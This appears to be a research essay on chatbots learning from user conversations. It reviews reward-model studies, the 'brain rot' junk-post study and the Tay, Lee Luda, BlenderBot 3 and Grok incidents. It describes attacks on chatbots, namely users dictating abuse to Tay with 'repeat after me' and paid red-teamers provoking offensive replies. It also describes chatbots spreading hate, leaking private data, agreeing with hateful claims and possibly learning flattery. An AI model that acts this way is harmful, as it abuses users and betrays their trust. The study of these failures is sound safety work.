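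Jin and colleagues call this feedback lightweight and realistic because the simulated user never supplies the right answer. It is lightweight, but few real users could always find the first error in an olympiad-style solution. Jin and colleagues also didn't compare the reasoning results with results from rewrites made without the feedback. On the standard chat tests, such rewrites produced most of the gains, so some of the 5.3 points may come from extra practice at mathematics.

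### Learning from real reactions

Peng and colleagues provide better evidence about real users, because they trained a reward model on WildChat reactions and then used it to improve a chatbot. A language model sorted the reactions into levels of satisfaction. The researchers discarded the remaining neutral ones and kept about 186,000 examples, each with a score y from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For an answer in its context, x, the reward model estimates the probability that the score exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and adds these up:

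R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 thus scores 2.6. This reward model learns roughly how satisfied a user would be, whereas conventional ones learn only which of two answers is better. It also needs no preference pairs.

The resulting eight-billion-weight reward model is competitive with conventional ones but not consistently better. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, while the best of eight conventional models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86.0%, higher than only one of the eight.

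In 572 examples, about 0.3% of the data, a user had complained although the chatbot was right to refuse a sensitive request. When Peng and colleagues left these complaints uncorrected, the smaller version of their reward model chose the proper refusal over a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% after correction. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on uncorrected complaints had learned to prefer the harmful answer.

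The correction also made the reward model less accurate on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on these fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the researchers do not dwell on. Trained on the uncorrected complaints, the reward model learned that refusing is almost always bad, and fixing a few hundred of them pushed it some way toward favoring refusals too much.

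Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train the same small Llama model that Jin and colleagues used. Llama wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 49.6% to 51.6% on the harder MATH-500. The same training with a conventional reward model produced 86.7% and 49.4%, so real reactions did at least as well as paid preference labels. The gains were larger on AlpacaEval (33.1 to 41.3) and Arena-Hard (55.7 to 63.5), which mostly measure how well people would like the answers. However, the prompts came from a curated collection, so raw conversation influenced the training only through the reactions, which had been heavily cleaned.

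One can also skip the reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a chatbot can often fix its answer once the user has complained. They compare how probable the model finds each token of the original answer before and after it sees the user's next message, o. The training signal for token i is

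Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet". The user objects that they asked for only YES or NO. Given this objection, the model assigns the extra words a much lower probability. If the probability of one of them drops from 0.5 to 0.05 (invented numbers), its signal is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to use that word in future. The signal can penalise the extra words without penalising the "YES".

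The gains from this method were modest. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, their Qwen3-8B model went from 62.5% to 63.3%, and the other three changed by 0.3 points or less. Scores for following instructions rose slightly in all four. The largest gain was 8.2 points on AlpacaEval for Qwen3-4B, but the same model scored 1.2 points lower on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers call their data raw, but the conversations came from WildFeedback, a curated subset of WildChat.

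They also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever the individual user finds rewarding. The danger is that if users reward flattery or manipulation, the model will learn to flatter or manipulate as readily as it learns to follow a format.

### What popular posts did to four models

A model that learns to predict what people post trains on the posts themselves, without anyone criticising or correcting its answers. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how training on posts affects models that have already finished their normal training in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*. They took posts from a collection of about one million on Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways.

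Under the engagement definition, a post is junk if it is fewer than 30 tokens long and has more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The matched control posts are more than 100 tokens long and have no more than 500 such reactions. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini separated junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and showing off, from thoughtful or informative posts. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

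The researchers continued pretraining four models on 1.22 million tokens of text, in five mixtures ranging from all control to all junk. They repeated the text three times and then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instruction-following examples. They matched the amount of text and the training procedure, so any difference between the junk and control versions should come from the content of the text.

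In Llama 3 8B, the engagement junk did serious damage. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 72.1% with all control text to 57.2% with all junk when the model had to reason step by step. On RULER-CWE, where a model must find the most common words in a long text, the score fell from 83.7 to 52.3. (The paper's abstract has slightly higher control scores, 74.9 and 84.4.)

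The other three models lost less reasoning ability, but the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, lost slightly more than Llama on long texts. Each cell below lists scores for the original model, the model after training on control text, and the model after training on engagement junk, in that order. The RULER column averages 13 tasks on long texts. AdvBench measures how harmfully a model responds to dangerous instructions, and psychopathy is scored from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations. Higher is worse in the last two columns.

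| Model | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 / 72.1 / 57.2 | 93.9 / 89.7 / 71.0 | 61.4 / 68.0 / 88.8 | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 / 88.0 / 83.5 | 93.3 / 92.9 / 88.6 | 37.8 / 43.2 / 44.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 / 38.1 / 31.4 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 47.6 | 67.0 / 71.2 / 88.0 | 9.5 / 4.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 / 90.3 / 86.4 | 95.0 / 94.1 / 93.3 | 23.2 / 39.0 / 46.4 | 21.5 / 0.8 / 2.1 |

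All four models scored lower on reasoning after training on junk text than after training on control text, by 3.9 to 14.9 points. Four models are too few to predict how large the drop would be in another model.

Llama's wrong answers suggest that training on junk posts made it less likely to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini classified the 501 errors that the junk-trained Llama made on ARC-Challenge and found that 74.8% of them had no reasoning before the answer. Short text explains part of this, since a version trained on posts chosen only for being short made 402 errors and left out the reasoning in 29.8% of them. In a separate comparison, training on viral posts lowered reasoning accuracy by 16.6 points compared with training on posts with no reactions, while training on short posts lowered it by 10 points compared with long ones. It is unclear why popularity matters so much. Viral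 posts were somewhat angrier and more negative, but the difference in toxicity was small.

Further training did not fully repair the model. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged Llama on 50,000 instruction examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and it still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning. More pretraining on clean web text helped less. When GPT-4o-mini criticised the answers and Llama revised them, the missing reasoning mostly returned after six rounds, but this was partly due to the stronger model's knowledge. When Llama criticised its own answers, the problem got worse.

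However, the damage may not be permanent. The repair used only one general-purpose dataset and very little training by industry standards, and a developer who noticed the problem could go back to the undamaged model.

### How far the "brain rot" result holds

The personality results are the weakest part of the study, though they got much of the attention. Fortune (2025) reported that junk had brought out dark traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. Psychopathy rose sharply only in Llama, and about half of the rise came from the control text of long, unpopular posts, which alone took the score from 2.2 to 39.7. In Qwen3 4B, psychopathy fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after junk. Llama's narcissism score fell from 33.5 to 21.9 after control text and rose to 47.0 after junk. A score that moves this much after a little training on the control text probably reflects fragile test answers more than a character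 the model has acquired.

Training on control text also made all four models less safe. When junk was defined by quality, Llama's AdvBench risk rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after control text, almost as much as after junk (84.4). Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and much of the change here looks like the same effect.

If models got steadily worse as the share of junk rose, that would be good evidence that junk is the cause. Llama's reasoning does get steadily worse under the engagement definition, but several other measures do not. Qwen2.5 7B had an AdvBench risk of 61.0 with 80% junk and 44.4 with 100%. Under the quality definition, Llama's psychopathy score fell from 25.8 with no junk to 9.3 with 80% junk, then rose to 46.1 with 100%.

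Later versions of the paper add two comparisons that change how to interpret the main result. In one, Llama trained on C4, a standard collection of cleaned web pages. In the other, it trained on randomly chosen Twitter/X posts, the closest thing in the study to unfiltered data.

| Text used to train Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
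| Long, less popular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Clean web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, viral posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Llama lost 10.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it trained on clean web text alone, more than half of the 20 points it lost when it trained on junk. Random posts harmed reasoning no more than web pages did. They did far more damage to safety and the handling of long texts, which supports the worry about unfiltered posts. But much of the loss in reasoning came from how the researchers trained the model.

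The amount of damage also depends heavily on the size of each training step. With steps a tenth as large, the gap between junk and control on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. With steps ten times the original size, even the control text cut the score to 40.3. The model also learned less of the new text when the steps were smaller, so the smaller gap does not show that junk is harmless.

These results are hard to extend to large commercial models. The researchers tried one bigger model, Llama 3 70B, which lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on junk, but they report no control version of it. They also say they were not imitating ordinary pretraining, which mixes social media posts with far more text of other kinds. Single posts without their replies also represent conversation poorly. As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, a Reddit discussion can contain long arguments and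 explanations that a viral post does not.

No independent replication of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* seems to have appeared by October 2026. Fortune noted in October 2025 that the study had not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers submitted it to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. There is fairly good evidence that, under aggressive further training, short viral posts harm small models more than longer posts do, but the evidence doesn't support broader claims that social media ruins AI systems.

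### Selection and volume

Models do improve with more conversation if someone filters it first. Peng and colleagues' reward model improved as they added filtered reactions, and it improved further when the same number of reactions came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues likewise got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount from ten. A wide range of people seems to be one of the strengths of conversational data, and a small team of paid raters can't easily match it.

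Imperfect filtering can be enough. When junk was defined by quality, Llama scored 67.7 on reasoning after training on only junk posts and 77.6, about the same as the original model, when a fifth of the posts were good. When junk was defined as short viral posts, making a fifth of the posts good recovered only about 7 points, so the amount of filtering needed depends on the data.

Nobody has tested training on a very large amount of unfiltered conversation in a controlled way, so none of these studies shows that it would fail. More data can overcome some kinds of noise. If each user's verdict on an answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 11 users will be right about 92% of the time. But when users tend to make the same mistake, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each verdict is instead right only 30% of the time, the majority of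 11 will be right about 8% of the time. Users make this kind of shared mistake when they complain about proper refusals or approve a confident answer that nobody in the conversation can check. Collecting more chats will not remove these errors, so a person or another model has to recognise them.

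## What happened when chatbots learned from the public?

Several companies have released chatbots that went on to insult people or spread hateful claims. The usual explanation, that members of the public taught them to, is only partly true of the four best-known cases. Users dictated many of the worst tweets by Microsoft's Tay. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, reused private messages people had sent each other. Meta's BlenderBot 3 had not yet trained on its public users when it caused offence. xAI said that its chatbot, Grok, took its tone from posts it had just read.

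### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to the official website, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, along with material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised on the site that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each user.

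Within a few hours, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan and encouraged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Tay was soon praising Hitler and tweeting that feminists should die. It signed off just past midnight, about 16 hours after the launch, and Microsoft began deleting the most offensive tweets that morning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put the total at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

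About a week later, Microsoft accidentally turned Tay back on while working on it. The bot spammed its followers, and by March 31 its tweets were no longer visible to the public. Later that year Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which shut down conversations about politics and religion and stayed online until 2019.

### What Tay copied and what it learned

Tay might have produced an offensive tweet by repeating a message on command, reworking the message it was answering, or drawing on the public data Microsoft used to build it. It might also have drawn on what earlier users had told it, and only that last possibility would show that it had learned from the public after its launch.

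The Verge found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were dictated by users. A user would type "repeat after me", Tay would agree, and Tay would then post whatever the user typed next. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blog post by flyingpenguin, concludes from tens of thousands of tweets that dictation was almost always the cause. It adds that users posted screenshots of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to be speaking for itself. However, the post includes only a small, non-random sample of the tweets, so readers can't check how often dictation was the cause.

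Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that the root cause was poor software testing. According to flyingpenguin, Thomas traced the command to ALICE, an open-source chatbot library in which programmers write rules that pair a pattern in the user's message with a reply. If he is right, the command needed no machine learning, and Microsoft had failed to remove an old rule. Thomas inferred this from Tay's behavior, not its code, and Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed it.

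Dictation can't explain every tweet, though. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", which nobody had told it to repeat. IEEE Spectrum treats the reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed its attackers' language, but it is weak evidence. The tweet is dated March 23, so Tay would have had to learn from its users within hours, and the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch could have contained similar remarks. One commentary that Thomas links to argues that Tay was toxic before it talked to any users because Microsoft had filtered its training text badly.

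Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) describes another example, in which a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. This looks more like learning, but if Tay was answering the same user, it may only have shortened that user's message. A convincing test would check whether Tay repeated the claim to people who had never mentioned it, and did so more often as the day went on, but no such comparison seems to exist.

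Tay's tweets were also inconsistent. According to The Verge, Tay called feminism a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now" within the same 15 hours. A system that copies many speakers would contradict itself like this whether or not it was still learning.

The official catalogues of AI incidents present the case with more certainty. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which classes the case as an attack on Tay's training data. According to the entry, users' messages became training data, attackers used "repeat after me" to fill that data with abuse, and Tay later repeated the abuse to innocent users. If so, repetition and learning were two stages of one attack. This is plausible, and Microsoft hinted at learning when it told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". But the entry gives no measurements,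 and Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned. The case is good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot, but we can't infer much from it about how quickly a model learns from them.

### What Microsoft did not explain

Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement reported in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had done a lot of filtering, user studies and stress tests, but had overlooked one specific vulnerability, which a group of users exploited.

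BBC's *Tay* pointed out that Lee did not identify the vulnerability. "Repeat after me" is the obvious candidate, but he could also have meant the way Tay learned from its users. According to Spokane Public Radio, Tay had no safeguard against words such as "Hitler". Microsoft had built in some protection, since Tay gave safe, prepared answers about certain subjects, including the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. What else the filters covered is unknown.

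Microsoft also did not release enough information to show what Tay learned. It did not explain whether users' messages changed Tay's model, added to a stock of possible replies, or only affected later replies to the same person. Nor did it say what share of Tay's tweets were offensive or who was watching the account.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that the missing details matter less than Microsoft's decision to release such a system without close supervision. Ordinary software stays the same after testing, so its developers can usually explain its errors. Software that changes in response to its users may behave in ways that nobody saw in testing. Miller and colleagues conclude that such software always has this sort of vulnerability and that its developers should expect to be surprised. They also argue that if staff had checked Tay's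 tweets before they went out, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones and the attackers would have lost their audience.

Checking every tweet would have been feasible. At 100 tweets a minute, nine people who each took five seconds per tweet could have kept up on average. There was good reason to watch the account closely whether or not Thomas is right about the forgotten rule. But if he is right, Tay's main fault was an ordinary bug that routine testing should have caught, and the incident gives much less support to the general argument about learning software.

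### XiaoIce and SimSimi

Microsoft had reason to expect a better reception for Tay, because it had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. Reports of XiaoIce's use differ. Lee wrote that some 40 million people used it, Fortune gave 15 million on the social network Weibo, and Silicon UK reported 40 million conversations rather than people. By any of these counts, XiaoIce had far more exposure to the public than Tay had in 16 hours.

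No one has established why XiaoIce fared better. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the technology journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship may have protected it. Censors delete forbidden messages, and users hold back because they could lose their accounts. Bright offered this as an intuition, and the explanation fits political subjects better than ordinary insults.

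The audience may have mattered too. People often confided in XiaoIce after a break-up or losing a job, and they had little to gain from teaching it slurs, while Tay's attackers could show off each success publicly on Twitter. The chatbots also operated in different countries and may have had different filters, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

Reuters reported in August 2017 that Tencent had removed XiaoIce and another chatbot from the messaging app QQ after both gave answers that users found unpatriotic. One of XiaoIce's answers was that its Chinese dream was to go to America. This was a failure by Chinese standards, but many developers elsewhere would not have counted it as one.

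SimSimi is a simpler example of the public teaching a chatbot, because that was the point of the app. It dates from 2002 and lets users teach it how to respond to a message, so one person's joke can become the answer a stranger receives. Thailand banned it in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. In April 2018 the app was suspended in Brazil over sexual language, bullying and death threats, which caused particular alarm because it was popular with children.

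### Lee Luda and private messages

In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. Luda used the words of people who had not intended to teach a chatbot. About 750,000 people chatted with it in roughly three weeks. The Guardian reported in January 2021 that Luda had told users it hated lesbians and had made other hostile remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab apologised and withdrew it that month.

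South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated where Luda's language had come from and published its decision in April 2021. Scatter Lab ran two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed people's relationships using conversations they submitted from the messaging service KakaoTalk. The company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from about 600,000 users. It also built a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which the model picked Luda's replies.

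Luda learned to choose a reply that suited the conversation from a fixed stock, so its hateful replies were most likely things that a real person had once typed to somebody else. A chatbot that writes its answers one token at a time, by contrast, can produce a hateful sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. With Luda, a remark between friends, perhaps a joke or one side of a quarrel, reached strangers without its context. Users could still draw out such replies with leading questions, but they did not need to teach Luda anything first.

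The same design exposed personal information. Users shared screenshots in which Luda seemed to give out names, addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab said it had filtered out identifying details, but that some names remained. The commission found that the company had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. If a message in the reply database still contained an address, Luda could send that message to anyone whose question it seemed to answer.

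Consent was the other problem. The two apps mentioned developing new services in their privacy policies and treated logging in as agreement. The commission ruled that users could not have expected this to cover a chatbot built from their private conversations. It also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted a sample of messages on the code-sharing site GitHub.

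The commission imposed penalties totalling 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time), or roughly 170 won (15 cents) for each of the 600,000 people whose messages trained the model. That seems too small to deter a large company, but the decision was an early example of a regulator punishing an AI developer for how it handled training data.

Conversations are harder to license than other personal data because each one has at least two authors. A person who submitted a chat to Science of Love also submitted everything their partner had written, and the partner may never have heard of the app. The opt-out settings in today's chatbots have a similar gap, because they let users decide about their own chats but not about messages they wrote that someone else pastes in.

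### BlenderBot 3

Meta designed BlenderBot 3 to learn from the public in a more controlled way and released it to adults in the United States in August 2022. The chatbot could search the internet and remember earlier parts of a conversation. Users could mark a reply as good or bad and explain what was wrong with it. Meta planned to train later versions on conversations that users agreed to share.

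The chatbot caused embarrassment within days. It falsely told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president, and it repeated antisemitic claims about Jews and the economy. It also told the BBC that Meta exploits people for money.

Meta had expected some of this. A safety classifier, backed up by a list of banned words, checked messages from both the user and BlenderBot, and the chatbot changed the subject when either flagged a message. Before starting, users had to acknowledge that BlenderBot might make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke it on purpose.

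Three days after launching the chatbot, Meta reported that it had collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants had given feedback on a total of 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. They flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. If the percentages apply to all 260,000 messages, users flagged about 286 as inappropriate.

Meta's reported rate is low for a single reply, but if inappropriate replies occur independently, about 2.2% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one. A service that sends a million replies a day would send about 1,100 inappropriate ones. The true rate may be higher, since a user who deliberately provoked an antisemitic reply, or who agrees with it, has little reason to flag it.

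BlenderBot did not learn these early failures from the demo's users, because Meta was storing their conversations for later training and the model did not update itself as people talked. The offensive replies more likely came from its original training text or from what it found online. Meta had built the chatbot on OPT-175B, a language model whose pretraining data included Reddit discussions. The error about Trump could also have arisen without anyone deliberately teaching it to the model. A lot of text from 2017 to early 2021 correctly calls him the president, and a model trained on it can easily repeat the claim after it has become false.

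Meta later trained a chatbot on the public's conversations with its BlenderBot 3 demo. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the updated model, BlenderBot 3x, and the methods meant to help it learn from helpful users while ignoring those who were trying to trick the chatbot. People preferred the new model to BlenderBot 3, and it gave safer replies to difficult messages. Meta ran this evaluation itself, but the results are consistent with studies of WildChat, in which researchers improved a model using real users' reactions after filtering them.

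### Grok

Grok shows how other people's posts can change a chatbot's behaviour without further training. When a user tags it on X, it reads the thread before replying. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Its developer, xAI, deleted posts and switched off Grok's replies that afternoon.

xAI explained the cause on July 12 in a series of posts from Grok's own account. It apologised and blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's input, which had been active for about 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions. They told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI reported that it had run experiments to find out which lines were responsible, and that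 these lines had made Grok reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

According to xAI, the model's weights stayed the same, but a change to its instructions gave hostile threads much more influence over its output. Under the new instructions, Grok had to match a thread's style, even if the thread was antisemitic. If this account is right, removing the instructions would be enough to stop the behaviour, without retraining the model or removing anything from its training data.

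The worst posts appeared soon after the update, which supports this explanation. But no outside group seems to have tested it, and xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of code instead of the model. xAI had also recently told Grok, in its published instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed that line on July 8 too, so more than one instruction may have contributed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a broader explanation at the time, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

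Training still mattered, because a thread can only prompt a model to write something it is already able to write. When Grok commented on a Jewish surname, it used a stock phrase from antisemitic memes, which it had presumably learned in training. The Swiss data protection commissioner found that Grok's training data includes posts by X users. X may therefore have supplied both the phrase and the posts that prompted Grok to use it.

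### Four causes compared

| Chatbot | Likely source of the offensive replies | Had the model trained on that source? | Most direct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Messages dictated by users, plus some remarks of unknown origin | Not disclosed | Remove the repeat command |
| Lee Luda | Private messages stored as possible replies | Yes, according to the regulator | Clean the stored replies and get proper consent |
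| BlenderBot 3 | Pretraining text and perhaps search results | Yes for pretraining text, no for search results | Filter the text and replies better |
| Grok | Hostile threads, combined with instructions to match them | Not necessary, according to xAI | Change the instructions |

These fixes are not interchangeable. Cleaner training data would not have stopped users from dictating to Tay, and new instructions would not have removed anyone's address from Luda's database. Checking each reply before it went out could have helped in all four cases, but BlenderBot 3 had such a check and still produced offensive replies. (GPT-4chan, a 2022 model that its maker deliberately trained on 4chan posts, is a more direct example of a model imitating abusive speech.)

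## How does a model pick up toxic behaviour from the speech it imitates?

A model that learns from rude conversation is rude about as often as the people it imitates, and mostly in the same situations. It can also learn harmful habits from friendly conversation, since a reply like "I agree" does harm when the other person has just said something hateful. Experiments since 2025 have found that training a model on a few thousand bad examples on one subject can make it behave badly on many others.

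### Inherited rates

Two years before BlenderBot 3, Facebook's researchers measured how much toxic language an earlier version of the chatbot picked up from the conversations it was trained on. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) took a model of 2.7 billion weights, pretrained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit conversation, and had it reply to 2,000 conversations from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, a collection written by paid crowdworkers who were told not to use toxic language. They ran a safety classifier on the model's replies and on what people had written in the two collections. They also tested the model after fine-tuning it on ConvAI2 and three other sets of curated dialogue. The table gives the share of messages that the classifier flagged.

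| Who wrote the reply | Reddit conversations | ConvAI2 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| Model trained on Reddit | 19.3% | 8.1% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 10.0% | 1.8% |

In Reddit conversations, the Reddit-trained model was about as toxic as the people there, or slightly more so. In polite conversations, its rate of toxic replies fell by more than half, though it still offended twice as often as the crowdworkers did. The model's weights were the same in both settings, so it had learned something about when people tend to be rude as well as how often.

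Fine-tuning on curated dialogue roughly halved the rate on Reddit conversations and cut it by more than three quarters on ConvAI2. The ConvAI2 rate fell below the crowdworkers' own, which may be because the model searched for a highly probable reply instead of sampling at random, and such replies tend to be bland.

The model was offensive even though it used few swear words. Redditors used a word from a list of offensive terms in 8.8% of their messages and the Reddit-trained model in only 4.9%, yet the classifier flagged the model's messages more often. Blocking the fine-tuned model from using listed words reduced the flagged share on Reddit conversations only from 10.0% to between 7.9% and 9.1%, depending on the list. The classifier also makes mistakes, but a word list clearly misses most offensive messages.

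One model can also imitate very different kinds of speaker. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller model on Reddit messages with a label for the style of each reply, so that they could later request one. The classifier flagged 16.1% of the model's replies when they gave no label, 3.8% when they asked for calm replies and 85.9% when they asked for cruel ones. A model with a low average rate may therefore have learned cruelty but not shown it because nothing in the conversation has prompted it.

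### What happened under attack

Users who wanted to make a chatbot say offensive things usually succeeded. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to try this in 14-turn conversations with several chatbots. The 5,784 conversations contained about 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Open questions about sensitive topics elicited offensive replies more effectively than swearing did. Workers also got better at provoking a bot during a conversation, apparently because they found its weak points.

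The researchers used these conversations to train a better safety classifier. As in BlenderBot 3, the chatbot changes the subject when the classifier flags a message, for example by offering to talk about paddleboarding.

Their other main remedy builds safety into the chatbot's weights, so that nobody can remove it by switching off the classifier. Before fine-tuning, the researchers run a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flags the last message or the reply, replace the reply with a change of subject. For example, someone in the data writes that they hate everyone and gets the answer "I accept that I hate you too." The edited version keeps the hostile message but answers it by proposing another topic, so the model learns a harmless response to hostility.

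To compare the remedies, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations from the attacks, had each system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply.

| System | Replies judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Reddit | 57.2% |
| Same model after fine-tuning on curated dialogue | 55.0% |
| Best version with safety trained in | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned model with an ordinary safety classifier | 87.2% |
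| Fine-tuned model with the classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% |

Curated dialogue had made the model much more polite in ordinary conversation, but it gave no protection here. Not every failure was serious. The raters thought that 18.3% of the fine-tuned model's replies would draw objections from fewer than a tenth of people, and that 12.2% would seem unsafe to most people.

Safety training helped, but partly by making the model evasive. Only 1.6% of the best version's replies to Reddit conversations were flagged, but it changed the subject in 53.2% of them. It almost never did this in polite conversation, and people found it about as engaging as the original model.

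Even the best classifier in the table missed about one bad reply in eighteen. If failures were independent, a user who prompted ten bad replies would get at least one past the classifier about 44% of the time. The figure could be higher for a new kind of attack, because the researchers collected the test conversations the same way as the classifier's training data.

Xu and colleagues also tried cleaning the Reddit data before training smaller models. Dropping every example with a flagged message kept 70% of the data and cut the flagged share of replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Dropping every author whose posts were flagged more than 12% of the time kept only 30% of the data, yet the flagged share fell only to 11.1%. The researchers conclude that much toxic language comes from people who are otherwise civil, so removing the worst users from a dataset is a wasteful way to clean it.

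### Replies that are harmful only in context

One of the attackers told the chatbot that old people are gross. The fine-tuned model replied, "Old people are gross, I agree," and then talked about its dogs. Agreement is normal in friendly conversation, and Xu and colleagues mention that chatbots of this kind tend to agree with the user and often copy what the user has written. A model could therefore learn this habit from entirely polite text, so taking insults out of the training data would not remove it.

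*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiaSafety, a dataset of roughly 11,000 message-reply pairs for studying replies whose safety depends on context. Annotators first saw each reply alone, and the researchers kept it only if it seemed safe. Each pair is labelled according to whether the reply is still safe as a response to the message. For example, "I think so" seems safe on its own, but it is a racist statement when it answers the claim that all black people are violent.

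The taxonomy calls this kind of reply toxicity agreement. Another category, risk ignorance, covers replies that overlook a danger to the user's health. In the paper's example, a user asks whether suicide is the only way to end everything, and the chatbot casually answers that it is a good option. The answer contains no offensive words. People might say the same thing about a restaurant, and a model that has mostly seen people recommend things to each other could easily produce it. The dataset also covers veiled insults and biased opinions about groups.

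Unauthorised expertise, the remaining category in the dataset, is harder to defend. Sun and colleagues count it as unsafe for a general chatbot to give medical advice without professional qualifications. In one example, a chatbot tells a user that pneumonia can cause blood in the urine and may lead to death. The rule was sensible in 2021, when chatbots constantly made things up. Many people now ask chatbots about their health, and a rule that condemns every answer doesn't separate good advice from dangerous advice. It matters more whether the advice is right and whether the chatbot recognises when someone needs a doctor. Imitating human conversation helps with neither, because forum members also give confident medical advice without qualifications.

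Existing safety tools did badly on DiaSafety, partly because the researchers had removed every reply that looked unsafe on its own, which is what most tools look for. So they recommend checking a reply twice, once alone and once with its context. When they tested BlenderBot and two other chatbots this way, all three had more trouble with context than with openly offensive language. A safety score based only on the wording of replies will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

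### GPT-4chan

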